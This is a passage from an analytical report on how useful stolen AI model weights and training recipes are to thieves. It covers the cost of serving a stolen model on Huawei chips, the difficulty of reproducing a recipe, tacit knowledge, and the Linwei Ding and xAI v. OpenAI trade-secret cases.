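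Huawei closed much of that gap within a year. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), published in August, reported serving DeepSeek models on 144 Ascend 910C chips. The system handled 17,280 simultaneous requests at 20 tokens per second each, or about 345,000 tokens per second overall. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon both supported it from the first day. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had already adapted V4-Flash to more than eight chip architectures.

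But Huawei had worked closely with DeepSeek before the release, the South China Morning Post reported, and the two companies could fit the model and the chips to each other. The study by Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, is a better guide to what users face without that help. Yu deployed a 300 GB version of V4-Flash that graded other models' answers and a 540 GB version that could also interpret images, both on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips.

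Both models eventually worked, and the second matched or beat its reference scores on a standard image-understanding test. Making them work required twelve corrections to the source code of Huawei's version of vLLM. Yu also had to turn off several speed features that caused errors. One bug silently garbled the model's calculations wherever they passed from one half of the machine to the other. The chips crashed intermittently under load, so Yu set up a program to check the service every 30 seconds and restart it when it failed. The grading model's total output peaked at about four simultaneous requests, and at six, each request had slowed roughly fivefold.

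Yu concludes that engineering effort costs more than the hardware. The study covers one machine and one version of the software, and Yu chose models that use the software's least tested features. vLLM's tutorial *DeepSeek V4 Flash* gives step-by-step instructions for running the text model on a single eight-chip Huawei server, so a thief using the standard set-up would have an easier time. A trillion-parameter model would be harder to run. Yu's 64 GB chips each have 59 GB usable, so one terabyte of weights needs 17 chips, one more than the machine holds. Splitting a model between machines also relies on more untested code.

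DeepSeek has since published much of the know-how that Yu lacked. In October 2026 it released DeepInfer, its in-house serving software, for both Nvidia and Huawei chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026). In early December it added the code it uses to run its public V4.1 Flash service on Huawei hardware. According to 叶 (*DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, 2026), that service takes a median of 277 milliseconds to start answering, with inputs averaging 98,000 tokens, and generates 138 tokens per second per request.

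Zhong Xinlong, an AI researcher at the Chinese institute CCID, explains in 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) that DeepSeek's release leaves out parts of its system that share stored results between machines and balance the load. Those parts matter for cost because DeepSeek's service could reuse earlier results for the 97.2 per cent of input tokens that matched text it had already processed. A thief with few users would have far fewer results to reuse, though it would also have much less text to process.

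### Where a closed model is harder

This public work helps a thief only if the stolen model resembles a published one. A closed developer may use an architecture that no public program supports, store the weights in its own format, or write its serving code for chips that the thief can't buy. The thief then has to rewrite the serving code. AMD's engineers needed most of a month to reach good performance with V4, even though they had the published weights, a technical report and their own company's chips. For a criminal group without such engineers, an unfamiliar format could make the file useless.

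Converting the weights to a standard format can avoid some of these problems, but it reduces accuracy or takes more memory, as the AMD testers' larger version did. The thief may also lack parts of the original system. Many developers speed up their models with a small add-on that guesses the next few tokens for the main model to check. Without it, the model gives the same answers more slowly. Losing search tools or a programming environment does more harm, because a model trained to rely on them will do worse on tasks that require them. A capable company can still use a stolen model, but these problems can delay the first useful results by weeks and leave the company with a weaker product than the victim sells.

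### Ord's argument about the cost of serving

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that stolen weights lose value as models use more computing power to produce each answer. He considers a scenario in which training stays at about the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, while the compute used at deployment grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-sized model, which falls about fourfold a year as chips and algorithms improve. The thief would still have to pay for the computing power to run the model, and using it "at anything like the scale" of today's leading models would cost far more than the theft saved.

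The argument depends mostly on the condition about scale. A thief who wanted a model to work on 100 difficult problems a day, using 10 million tokens on each, would need a billion tokens a day. Shan and colleagues estimate that V4-Pro costs as little as $0.156 per million output tokens on the best hardware, which comes to about $156 a day.

A small user can't reach that price, because chips are much less efficient when they handle few requests at once. *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) ran a slightly trimmed DeepSeek-V3 on one server with eight H200s and found that total output rose about twentyfold as the number of simultaneous requests went from 2 to 768. Even at twenty times the best price, the thief would pay about $3,100 a day, or $1.1 million a year. A company serving a million such tasks a day at the best price would pay about $570 million a year. These figures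 are rough because they combine different models and chips, and a stronger model would probably cost more per token, but no plausible correction would close the gap. The small thief's cost is also tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading system.

Time may limit a small thief more than money does. At 138 tokens per second, a single stream takes about 20 hours to write 10 million tokens, though splitting the work among several copies of the model shortens this. Ord points out that users can concentrate compute where it helps, using a thousand times the normal amount on a hard mathematical problem and very little on an easy question. An intelligence agency looking for flaws in one piece of software would concentrate its compute this way.

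Ord's argument is strongest for a commercial rival that wants to sell the stolen model to the public. Such a rival needs many chips, and Chinese developers have been short of them even for their own models. DeepSeek warned at V4's launch that its capacity would remain limited until the second half of the year, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company expected to cut V4-Pro's price once Huawei made more of its new Ascend 950 processors.

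The other premise, that training has stopped growing, now looks doubtful. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that using more compute for initial training was still improving models. Ord also considers developers who spend the extra compute during training, for example by having a model work at length on problems and training its successor on the best solutions. The weights then contain the benefit of that compute, and a thief gets it without paying for it. As developers do more of this, stolen weights become more valuable to every kind of thief.

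### What running a model teaches

A thief can adapt a stolen model as well as run it, at least if the model resembles a published one. SGLang's developers released tools for further training V4 on launch day, and Huawei supplied sample code for fine-tuning it. But every version made this way starts from the same stolen base, and to match a better model that the victim releases later, the thief would need to train a new base model. The weights don't include the training data, the training code or a record of the experiments that showed the developer which choices worked, and the thief can't recover these by running the calculation backwards. Unless the stolen model is capable enough to do some of the research itself, the thief's product will become outdated.

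People who can read the weights can learn some of the model's design choices. The dimensions of the arrays show how many layers the network has, how wide they are and, in models that divide the work among specialised sub-networks ("experts"), how many experts there are. The precision of the numbers shows how far the developer could compress them without spoiling the model. V4's design shrinks the working memory for a million-token text about fiftyfold. A rival's engineer who found a similar design in a stolen file would learn that the technique works in a large model, and could stop spending time on alternatives that didn't work.

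Other choices leave no visible trace in the weights file. Shan and colleagues describe how DeepSeek wrote custom code to make V4's calculations come out identically however requests were grouped, because small variations can make reinforcement learning unstable. DeepSeek also built a logging system that lets interrupted work resume without starting again. An engineer struggling with an unstable training run would want both more than the weights.

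## What it takes to reproduce a stolen training recipe

A training recipe, unlike a model's weights, contains the instructions for producing another model. To use it, a rival has to identify which parts matter, understand them, adapt them to its own chips, data and code, test them in small runs, combine them, train at full scale and diagnose any problems. A developer that already trains large models has the staff and equipment to do all of this. Other thieves may get stuck at any step, and how soon they do depends partly on which part of the recipe they stole.

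### Compact and heavy insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code with new prompt formats and tuning tricks, which take a few sentences to explain.

DeepSeek's published recipe for V3 includes both a technique that is easy to pass on and a detail that is easy to leave out. V3 sends each token to a few of its many experts (specialised sub-networks). If some experts receive most of the tokens, the chips holding the others sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a different method. Each expert has its own number, which the software adds to the expert's score when deciding where to send a token. After each training step, the software lowers the number for overloaded experts and raises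 it for underloaded ones. An engineer could probably implement this within a day from a spoken description. But the person describing it might forget to mention that DeepSeek also kept a very small version of the old penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

The same report describes DualPipe, a schedule that keeps chips computing while data travels between them. DeepSeek combined it with custom code for moving data between servers and reworked how the chips use memory. Nobody could pass all this on in a conversation, and a thief would need most of it for any part to be useful.

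Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described compact secrets in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and said that people were surely trying to steal them and might be succeeding. He was asking for government help against espionage and gave no examples. It is unclear whether he meant that such a secret costs $100 million to find or is worth that much to its owner.

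*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay whose writer reports having no experience training language models, quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies frequently find improvements that cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 1.2. An improvement of that size would reduce the cost of a $600 million training run to $500 million.

The "Chinchilla" result of 2022 is simple to state but was expensive to find. For a given amount of compute, developers should train smaller models on more text than they had been doing. The essay suggests that this took years to discover partly because the experiments involved many very large training runs. A rival that stole the result would have avoided that search. It would still have had to check that the new proportions suited its own models, but comparing one new setting with the old one costs much less than exploring dozens.

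Some insights need almost no testing. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine used a negligible amount, typically because they do the same calculation more efficiently. An engineer can check such a method by confirming that the answers match, without training a model. These methods can still require many chips for a short time. One of them, ZeRO, splits a training algorithm's stored numbers across chips so that larger models fit in memory, and its developers used hardware equivalent to about 50 of Nvidia's H100s.

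### Finding and understanding the parts that matter

Choosing among thousands of stolen files takes a senior researcher who knows where the thief's own models are weak. Without one, the thief may overlook the most valuable files.

Developers can make a stolen training recipe harder to reproduce by limiting what an intruder can learn from any one team. At the third of RAND's five security levels, a developer gives its research teams meaningless codewords and allows only vetted summaries to pass between them. In RAND's illustration, an intruder who compromises the data team's systems learns how sensitive the recipe is to the data mixture, but gets none of its techniques or settings.

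Choosing well matters because a few items may hold most of the value. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two changes, Chinchilla and the switch from an older network design to the transformer, could account for most of the measured progress in language-model algorithms between 2017 and 2023. According to the 2026 essay, the same study found that five other popular changes together improved efficiency less than 1.5-fold.

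The two big changes also help more as models grow, so a thief with a small budget would gain less from them than the victim did. This weakens the earlier calculation that two years of stolen methods would cut the compute a rival needs to an eighth, since a rival would have to train at a similar scale to get the full saving. But both changes are public, and studies of public methods can't cover what closed developers have kept secret.

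A thief needs people who have trained similar models to understand a stolen recipe, because it records what the victim did but seldom why. For example, the best learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, depends on how much text the chips process per step. An experienced engineer whose cluster processes half as much text will change the learning rate too, while a novice will copy the number exactly and may get a run that learns slowly or collapses. Some of the reasoning is tacit knowledge that isn't in the stolen files.

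### Adapting the recipe to other chips, data and code

Adapting a recipe to different hardware requires a test cluster with the same chips as the planned run and engineers who can write low-level code for them. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, which matches the H100's peak speed but moves data between chips more slowly. Much of the company's engineering worked around that weakness. A thief with H100s would gain less from that work, and one whose chips have even slower connections might have to redesign it.

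The 2026 essay's guess is that, on a fixed set of chips, this kind of optimisation can make a hasty first version about 20 times more efficient, and that a threefold gain may remain many months later. These figures come from a non-expert's reading, but they give a sense of how much efficiency is lost by skipping the work. If DeepSeek had used its chips a third as efficiently, V3's final training run would have taken nearly six months instead of two.

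Data can matter even more. The essay compares GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000, with nanochat, a recent small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. The writer guesses that better training text cut the cost eightfold, more than cheaper hardware, better algorithms or better-tuned code did. A thief who has stolen only the victim's filtering rules must collect the raw text, run the filters over trillions of tokens, and have people read samples to check the quality. Otherwise the thief will train on worse data, and some of the recipe's settings may no longer suit that data.

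The victim's code will also rely on internal tools that the thief doesn't have, such as the software that assigns jobs to chips. The thief can rebuild those tools or reimplement the idea in its own training code. Reimplementing a compact idea is quick if the thief has its own training code or can adapt a public framework.

### Testing in small runs

Two researchers with a modest cluster can test a stolen technique by comparing small models trained with and without it. Barnett found that a developer limited to eight H100s could still have run the published experiments behind about half of the 36 innovations. The experiments that introduced AdamW, which became a standard training method, used 1.76 × 10¹⁹ operations. Running them on one H100 at 30 per cent of its peak speed would take about 16 hours and cost about $33.

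These figures leave out failed attempts and most of the later work of proving that a method holds up in large models. Among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the amount also grew about 2.5-fold each year. If that continues, Barnett expects the typical one to take 10²⁴ operations by 2028, or around $1.9 million on the same assumptions. He concludes that American chip export controls are unlikely to slow rivals' progress in algorithms, because their existing hardware is probably sufficient. If he is right, that hardware is also sufficient for testing most stolen algorithms.

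Small tests can mislead, however. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorted well-known techniques into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. In a small model, the second group did nothing or made it slightly worse. A thief with a small cluster might therefore test a valuable secret, see no benefit and discard it. It could avoid this mistake if it had also stolen the victim's results at several model sizes. Skipping the tests is worse, because a fault may appear only after weeks of full-scale training.

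### The value of knowing what failed

Suppose a developer spends $40 million testing 20 ideas at $2 million each, and two of them work. A thief who steals the finished code sees only the two successes and can check them for $4 million. Stealing the notes on the other 18 as well could save the thief up to $36 million on experiments that its own researchers might otherwise run.

The finished code is enough to match the victim's current model. Knowing which of the victim's experiments failed is more useful for the next model, when the thief has to choose its own experiments, so it helps a fast follower more than a rival that is still trying to copy the current model.

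Records of failure are harder to steal in full, because they are scattered across experiment logs, messages and researchers' memories. They are also less reliable than records of success. An idea may have failed because of a bug, because the test model was too small, or because it ran poorly on the victim's chips. To rule the idea out, a thief needs to know how the victim ran the test and have someone who has run such tests judge the result.

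### What the experiments cost

The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 covers only the final run. The company counted 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s and priced them at $2 each. Pretraining accounted for nearly all of the cost, and post-training for $10,000. DeepSeek had already tested most of V3's network design in its predecessor, V2.

The analysts behind the $500 million hardware estimate that RAND cites also estimated DeepSeek's total server investment at around $1.6 billion. Amodei, a competitor, said that DeepSeek, like his own company, had spent billions on research and development around the model. None of these figures is the cost of V3, because servers last for years and the same machines train and run other models.

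Other developers' accounts help to fill the gap. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used reports about OpenAI and the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers. They compared each company's research and development spending on compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind its models:

| Developer | Period | R&D spending on compute | Share spent on final runs | Other R&D compute per $1 of final runs |
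|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

If the same shares applied to V3, its final run would imply somewhere between $25 million and $58 million of compute in all.

The last column is a rough ceiling on how much compute a thief could save by knowing exactly what to do. Most thieves would save less, because the figure includes making synthetic training data and training models the companies never released, which a thief might also have to do. The shares are also uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on the estimated cost of its video model, Hailuo 02, and falls to about 12 per cent without the Hailuo models.

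Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share of their compute budgets on final training runs, since they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. American agencies list both among the companies accused of distilling American models, which would have given them more help than published papers alone. Both still spent several times as much on other research compute as on final runs. Neither is known to have had a complete stolen recipe, which might save more compute.

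The search that a thief can skip is also becoming more expensive. Epoch AI, the research group that published Denain and Wu's study, put OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute at about $9 billion for 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024.

### Combining techniques and scaling up

Techniques that work separately can interfere with each other. Two stability fixes, for example, may each help alone but slow learning when combined. Testing every combination of ten techniques would take 1,024 runs, so developers add a few at a time to a design they trust. V3's engineers kept V2's design and added the new balancing method and a training objective in which the model predicts several tokens ahead. A thief needs a technical lead with the experience to decide the order in which to add techniques, and enough chips for a series of medium-sized runs. A thief that adds every technique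 at once may get a weak model and not know which technique caused the problem.

Developers usually make some larger trial runs, known as "derisking runs", before they commit to the full one. The full run requires a cluster that few organisations have. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. DeepSeek-V3 needed far fewer chips, but still used 2,048 for almost two months. A thief without such a cluster can use the recipe only to make a smaller model, which benefits less from techniques that improve with scale.

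Scaling up also takes time, however skilled the team. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a follower that understood a rival's methods perfectly on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the leaders moved on. A thief can avoid some of this delay by stealing the recipe before the victim releases its model.

### Diagnosing failures

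During a large training run, the model's error can suddenly jump, chips can fail, and small arithmetic mistakes can build up unnoticed for days. Engineers respond by going back to an earlier saved copy of the model and rerunning that stretch with one component changed. This takes staff who have seen such failures before, software that records what every chip was doing, and spare chips for the reruns. DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier copy while pretraining V3, which suggests that it had found most of the faults in previous work.

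A thief's failures are harder to diagnose because the copy itself may be at fault. A file may be missing, an engineer may have misread a setting, or the recipe may rely on some property of the victim's chips. The victim's training logs would help a great deal. If the thief's error curve departs from the victim's after a thousand steps, its engineers know roughly where in the run to start looking. Without logs or experienced staff, a thief may not discover that its model is poor until the end of an expensive run.

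### Training on Huawei chips

Skilled engineers can still get stuck at these stages. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing three unnamed sources, reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to move from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend chips. According to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), which quotes the report, DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems while training its R2 model and went back to Nvidia chips for training, keeping Huawei's for inference. Even with Huawei engineers on site, the team couldn't complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, and DeepSeek had to delay the model. DeepSeek had designed its own recipe and had the chipmaker's help, while a thief trying to move a stolen recipe to the same chips couldn't expect both advantages.

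Training demands more of the hardware than serving a model does because thousands of chips must exchange results at every step, and the slowest connection holds back the rest. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's B200 could read its memory almost twice as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C, and that Western hardware also had faster connections between chips.

Chinese engineers have since made progress. In June 2026 a group including Huawei announced that it had completed post-training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) takes the details from a social media post by the Shenzhen government, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success. The group updated all the model's weights, which is harder than updating only a small part of them. But DeepSeek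 had already pretrained the model, so the announcement is not evidence that Ascend chips can handle pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage.

On September 30, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its core software libraries. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe an exchange in which Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek can't otherwise buy in sufficient numbers, and DeepSeek supplies the engineering that makes them useful for its models. They call Huawei's software "already mature" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027.

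DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that training on domestic chips is a major priority and that Huawei could start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cited a Chinese newspaper's report that the company would use Ascend chips for its next main model. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, identifies the chip as the new Ascend 950. A successful V5 would be the first good evidence that a Chinese developer can run a whole training recipe at this scale on Huawei hardware. It would also make theft more useful to other Chinese developers, who could build on the software DeepSeek has published instead of writing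 their own.

### A worked example

Suppose a fast follower steals two things from the same victim. One is an optimiser trick of about 20 lines, with a note on the best settings. The optimiser is the algorithm that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. The other is a 40,000-line reinforcement-learning pipeline, which sets the model thousands of tasks, scores its attempts and trains it on the results.

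In this hypothetical example, the follower has trained models of V3's size, has 2,000 chips like DeepSeek's at $2 an hour each, and has working pretraining code but no large reinforcement-learning system. The staff numbers, weeks and number of test runs below are also assumptions, chosen to be plausible for such a company.

| | Optimiser trick | Reinforcement-learning pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2 | 20 |
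| Reading and rewriting the code | 1 week | 11 weeks |
| Small runs | 24 runs, 48,800 chip-hours, 1 week | 60 runs, 300,000 chip-hours, 4 weeks |
| Larger tests | 2 runs, 140,000 chip-hours, 1 week | 10 runs, 400,000 chip-hours, 3 weeks |
| Full-size training | None beyond the next planned run | 2 attempts, 1.33 million chip-hours, 4 weeks |
| Total time | 3 weeks | 22 weeks |
| Labour | 6 person-weeks | 440 person-weeks |
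| Cost of compute | $0.4 million | $4.1 million |

The 24 small runs for the optimiser compare the old and new methods at three model sizes and four learning rates. The larger tests then compare the two methods again, with each run using 2.5 per cent of the chip-hours of V3's final training. If the new method performs better, the company uses it in the next model it already planned to train.

The pipeline takes longer mainly because its parts have to work together. Some of the 20 people rewrite the software that generates the model's attempts, and others rebuild the trainer or the tasks and scoring programs. An error in any of these can look like a failure of the method. If a scoring program accepts wrong answers, for instance, the model will learn to produce them.

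The figure for full-size training uses two estimates by Epoch AI's researchers. They assumed that training OpenAI's reasoning models took between 1 and 30 per cent of the compute used to train their base models, and the example uses 10 per cent. They also assumed that reinforcement learning keeps chips less busy than pretraining. At 10 per cent of peak speed, against 25 per cent for pretraining, each operation takes two and a half times as long, so one attempt lasts about two weeks on 2,000 chips. The example allows for one failed attempt before a successful one. Denain and Wu's study also gives a lower range for how busy the chips are, and at 5 per cent of peak speed the two attempts would take eight weeks and cost $2.7 million more.

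The pipeline costs about 11 times as much in compute and more than 70 times as much in labour, so this thief would run short of skilled people before running short of chips. RAND describes post-training methods as cheap and simple to apply, but that fits prompting and small-scale fine-tuning much better than a system like this one. Epoch AI expects developers with little compute to need their own reinforcement-learning infrastructure, even if they can distill a stronger model.

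The gap would shrink for a follower that already had a working reinforcement-learning system. Its engineers could read the stolen pipeline for ideas, such as a better way of scoring answers, and add each one to their own code. They would need few of the 40,000 lines, and the useful parts would be closer in size to the optimiser trick.

A rival that has never trained a large model would have no pretraining run in which to use the optimiser trick. It could in principle apply the pipeline to an open-weight model, but would first have to find the 20 people needed.

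Time may matter more to the follower than cost. Reproducing the recipe would take 22 weeks, or about five months, while the quick follower in the earlier catch-up model trailed the frontier by 4.4 months without stealing anything. If the victim had already released its model, the follower might reach the same level about as soon through its own work, and would gain mainly from what its engineers learned about building such systems. The optimiser trick would be ready in three weeks, in time for the follower's next model.

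## Getting the missing skill from hired experts and AI systems

A follower that lacks the staff to rebuild a stolen pipeline can hire people who have done such work before or hand some of the work to AI systems. How much either option helps depends on what the stolen documents leave out.

### What documents leave out

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he argued that people know more than they can tell. His best-known example is riding a bicycle. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he worked out that a cyclist who starts to fall must steer along a curve to stay upright, and that the sharpness of the curve depends on the angle of the tilt and the square of the speed. He observed that cyclists don't know this rule and that knowing it wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

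The same book has an example closer to the case of a stolen recipe. Polanyi watched a Hungarian factory try for a whole year to make a flawless light bulb with an imported glass-blowing machine, without success, while an identical machine was working well in Germany.

For *The TEA Set* (1974), the British sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories where physicists were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded from published descriptions alone, and those that did succeed had been in touch with people who had already built one.

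Training a model takes some know-how that people can't put into words. An engineer watching the error curve of a large run may judge that a sudden jump will settle by itself, without being able to say why. But much of what a recipe leaves out is ordinary information that nobody wrote down, such as which of two settings files is current. Code is also easier to copy than a laser, because a program gives nearly the same results wherever the chips and supporting software match. Stolen documents should therefore be more useful in AI than in the laser laboratories Collins studied, provided the thief has similar equipment.

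### The cost of moving know-how between willing partners

In *Technology Transfer by Multinational Firms* (1977), the economist David Teece measured the cost of passing on know-how when its owner is willing to share it. He studied 26 projects in which companies transferred production technology to other countries, and counted the engineers' time spent explaining the process, the training of staff, and the extra cost of production while the new plant's workers learned. These costs averaged 19 per cent of total project cost and ranged from 2 to 59 per cent. They were lower when the company had already transferred the same technology elsewhere.

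In *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities* (1995), Udo Zander and Bruce Kogut surveyed engineers at Swedish companies to learn why some manufacturing methods spread faster than others. Methods spread faster within a company if they were easy to teach or to write down in manuals or software. These traits did little to explain how soon competitors imitated a product.

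Gabriel Szulanski's *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (1996) examined 122 transfers of good practices between units of eight companies. Szulanski found that three obstacles mattered more than a lack of motivation, which managers commonly blamed for failures: the receiving unit's lack of absorptive capacity, uncertainty about why the practice worked, and a poor relationship between the two units.

A training recipe is easy to codify, the first of Zander and Kogut's traits, because most of it is already software. But the files seldom record the reasons behind a choice, which leaves a thief facing causal ambiguity, Szulanski's second obstacle. A thief also gets none of the teaching that Teece's companies paid for. These studies relied on managers' and engineers' own reports, mostly about manufacturing, so their numbers don't apply to AI. They do suggest that a thief will most need someone who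 can explain why the recipe works.

### Hiring people who already know

Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could simply buy absorptive capacity by hiring people, because newcomers need time to learn its routines. They cited a 1982 study by Lee and Allen, which found long delays before new technical staff settled in, especially those working on products and processes. They also doubted that a firm could buy it through consultants or takeovers.

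AI is a hard test for this argument because much of a researcher's skill is general. Leading developers build on the transformer, use similar software and read the same papers. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, recruited its founding team from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other established developers, and released its first large model that year. It had released Grok 4 by July 2025, and later claimed in court that OpenAI's competing update couldn't match Grok 4 on complex reasoning.

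xAI's later history fits Cohen and Levinthal better. The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026) reports that all 11 of the company's original co-founders had left by June 2026, and that Musk said it "was not built right first time around" and needed rebuilding. People leave companies for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that the original team lacked shared routines. Still, the company seems to have bought the ability to train a strong model within months, and then had trouble keeping it.

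xAI also hired a whole team and had the money for a very large cluster. A single recruit is in a weaker position, like the gatekeeper whose colleagues can't follow the explanation. One expert can tell a company which stolen files matter and what the victim's engineers meant by them, but can't rewrite 40,000 lines of code alone.

Governments also recruit experts, as they have long done for chip factories and weapons programmes. Lohn told the US commission that China attracts AI researchers with rewards, as in its Thousand Talents programme, and also pressures people to return, as in Operation Fox Hunt. He thought American policies had helped China by driving foreign researchers away, and recommended visas that would keep them.

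### The engineer who copied Google's designs

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the systems that connect thousands of chips to train large models. According to The Wire China, he pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the notes program on his laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. By December 2023 he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages, in which prosecutors counted 105 trade secrets. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) says the material covered the designs of Google's own AI chips, its use of Nvidia chips, the network cards that connect the chips and the software that coordinates them all.

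The uploads began in May 2022, the month Ding first spoke to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that soon offered him the job of chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. In one of his slides, he promised investors he would replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform and then adapt it to Chinese conditions.

A jury found Ding guilty in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months less a day in prison and two years of supervised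 release. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine that Business Today reports as $25,000 and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports as $2,500.

Ding has appealed, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with the theft (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

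Nobody has shown that anyone used the files. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent them to anybody or opened them after uploading them. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, testified that it was "very implausible" that someone could replicate Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. As a defence witness, he had reason to play down their value, but much of the material does concern chips that only Google has and software written for them.

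Zhisuan couldn't have done much with better files either. In October 2023 it had two full-time employees and one part-timer. Earlier that year Sinovation Ventures, a Chinese investment firm, had turned down a pitch by Ding and Rongshu's chairman because it lacked the technical details needed to judge whether the plan was feasible. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

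Ding's main gain from Google was credibility. MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator, took a 7 per cent stake in Zhisuan in November 2023. Days later, Ding told an audience at its investor event that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build systems on Google's scale. Chinese employers had been less impressed. One rejected him for having too little experience in developing graphics chips. Another told his recruiter that Google built most of its infrastructure itself, so its staff might not adapt well elsewhere, which is the same objection that Cohen and Levinthal raised.

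Google stopped Ding before he moved to China, so the case can't show how useful the files would have been to a stronger company. His list of prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned maker of supercomputers. Its engineers would probably have understood much more of the material than his own staff did, and they could have questioned him about it. When Rongshu's chairman asked whether Google's internal library was confidential, Ding replied that the documents were, but that knowledge was not once an employee had left.

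### xAI's claims against OpenAI

OpenAI would have easily understood a competitor's training recipe, so xAI's lawsuits are a better test of what departing staff can carry to a capable rival. Tishler (2026) recounts in *XAI V. OpenAI* that eight engineers and executives allegedly left xAI for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025. xAI accused two of the engineers, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, of copying its source code and other confidential material as they left.

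Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* reports xAI's allegation that Li copied the files in late July and resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI found the copying on August 11 during a routine review of security logs, and said he then confessed in meetings and in a handwritten note. Li has denied wrongdoing. A court barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its data had been deleted, and OpenAI withdrew its offer, so he never worked there.

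xAI then argued that its secrets had reached OpenAI earlier, in Li's job interview. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, the company alleged that Li had prepared slides with details of its training recipes, the methods that gave the best results and the problems it had met in training Grok 4. If the slides were as detailed as xAI claimed, they held the kind of compact knowledge that a capable rival can apply to its own next model. They also included some of the failures, which finished code doesn't record.

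Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in June 2026 without letting xAI amend it again. She found no facts suggesting that OpenAI's engineers knew, or should have known, that they were hearing trade secrets, and noted that the level of detail was unclear. Passively receiving a secret would not have been enough for liability anyway. MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reports that xAI filed its opening brief in August. Lin ruled before the two sides exchanged evidence, so no court has examined what Li told his interviewers or whether OpenAI used it.

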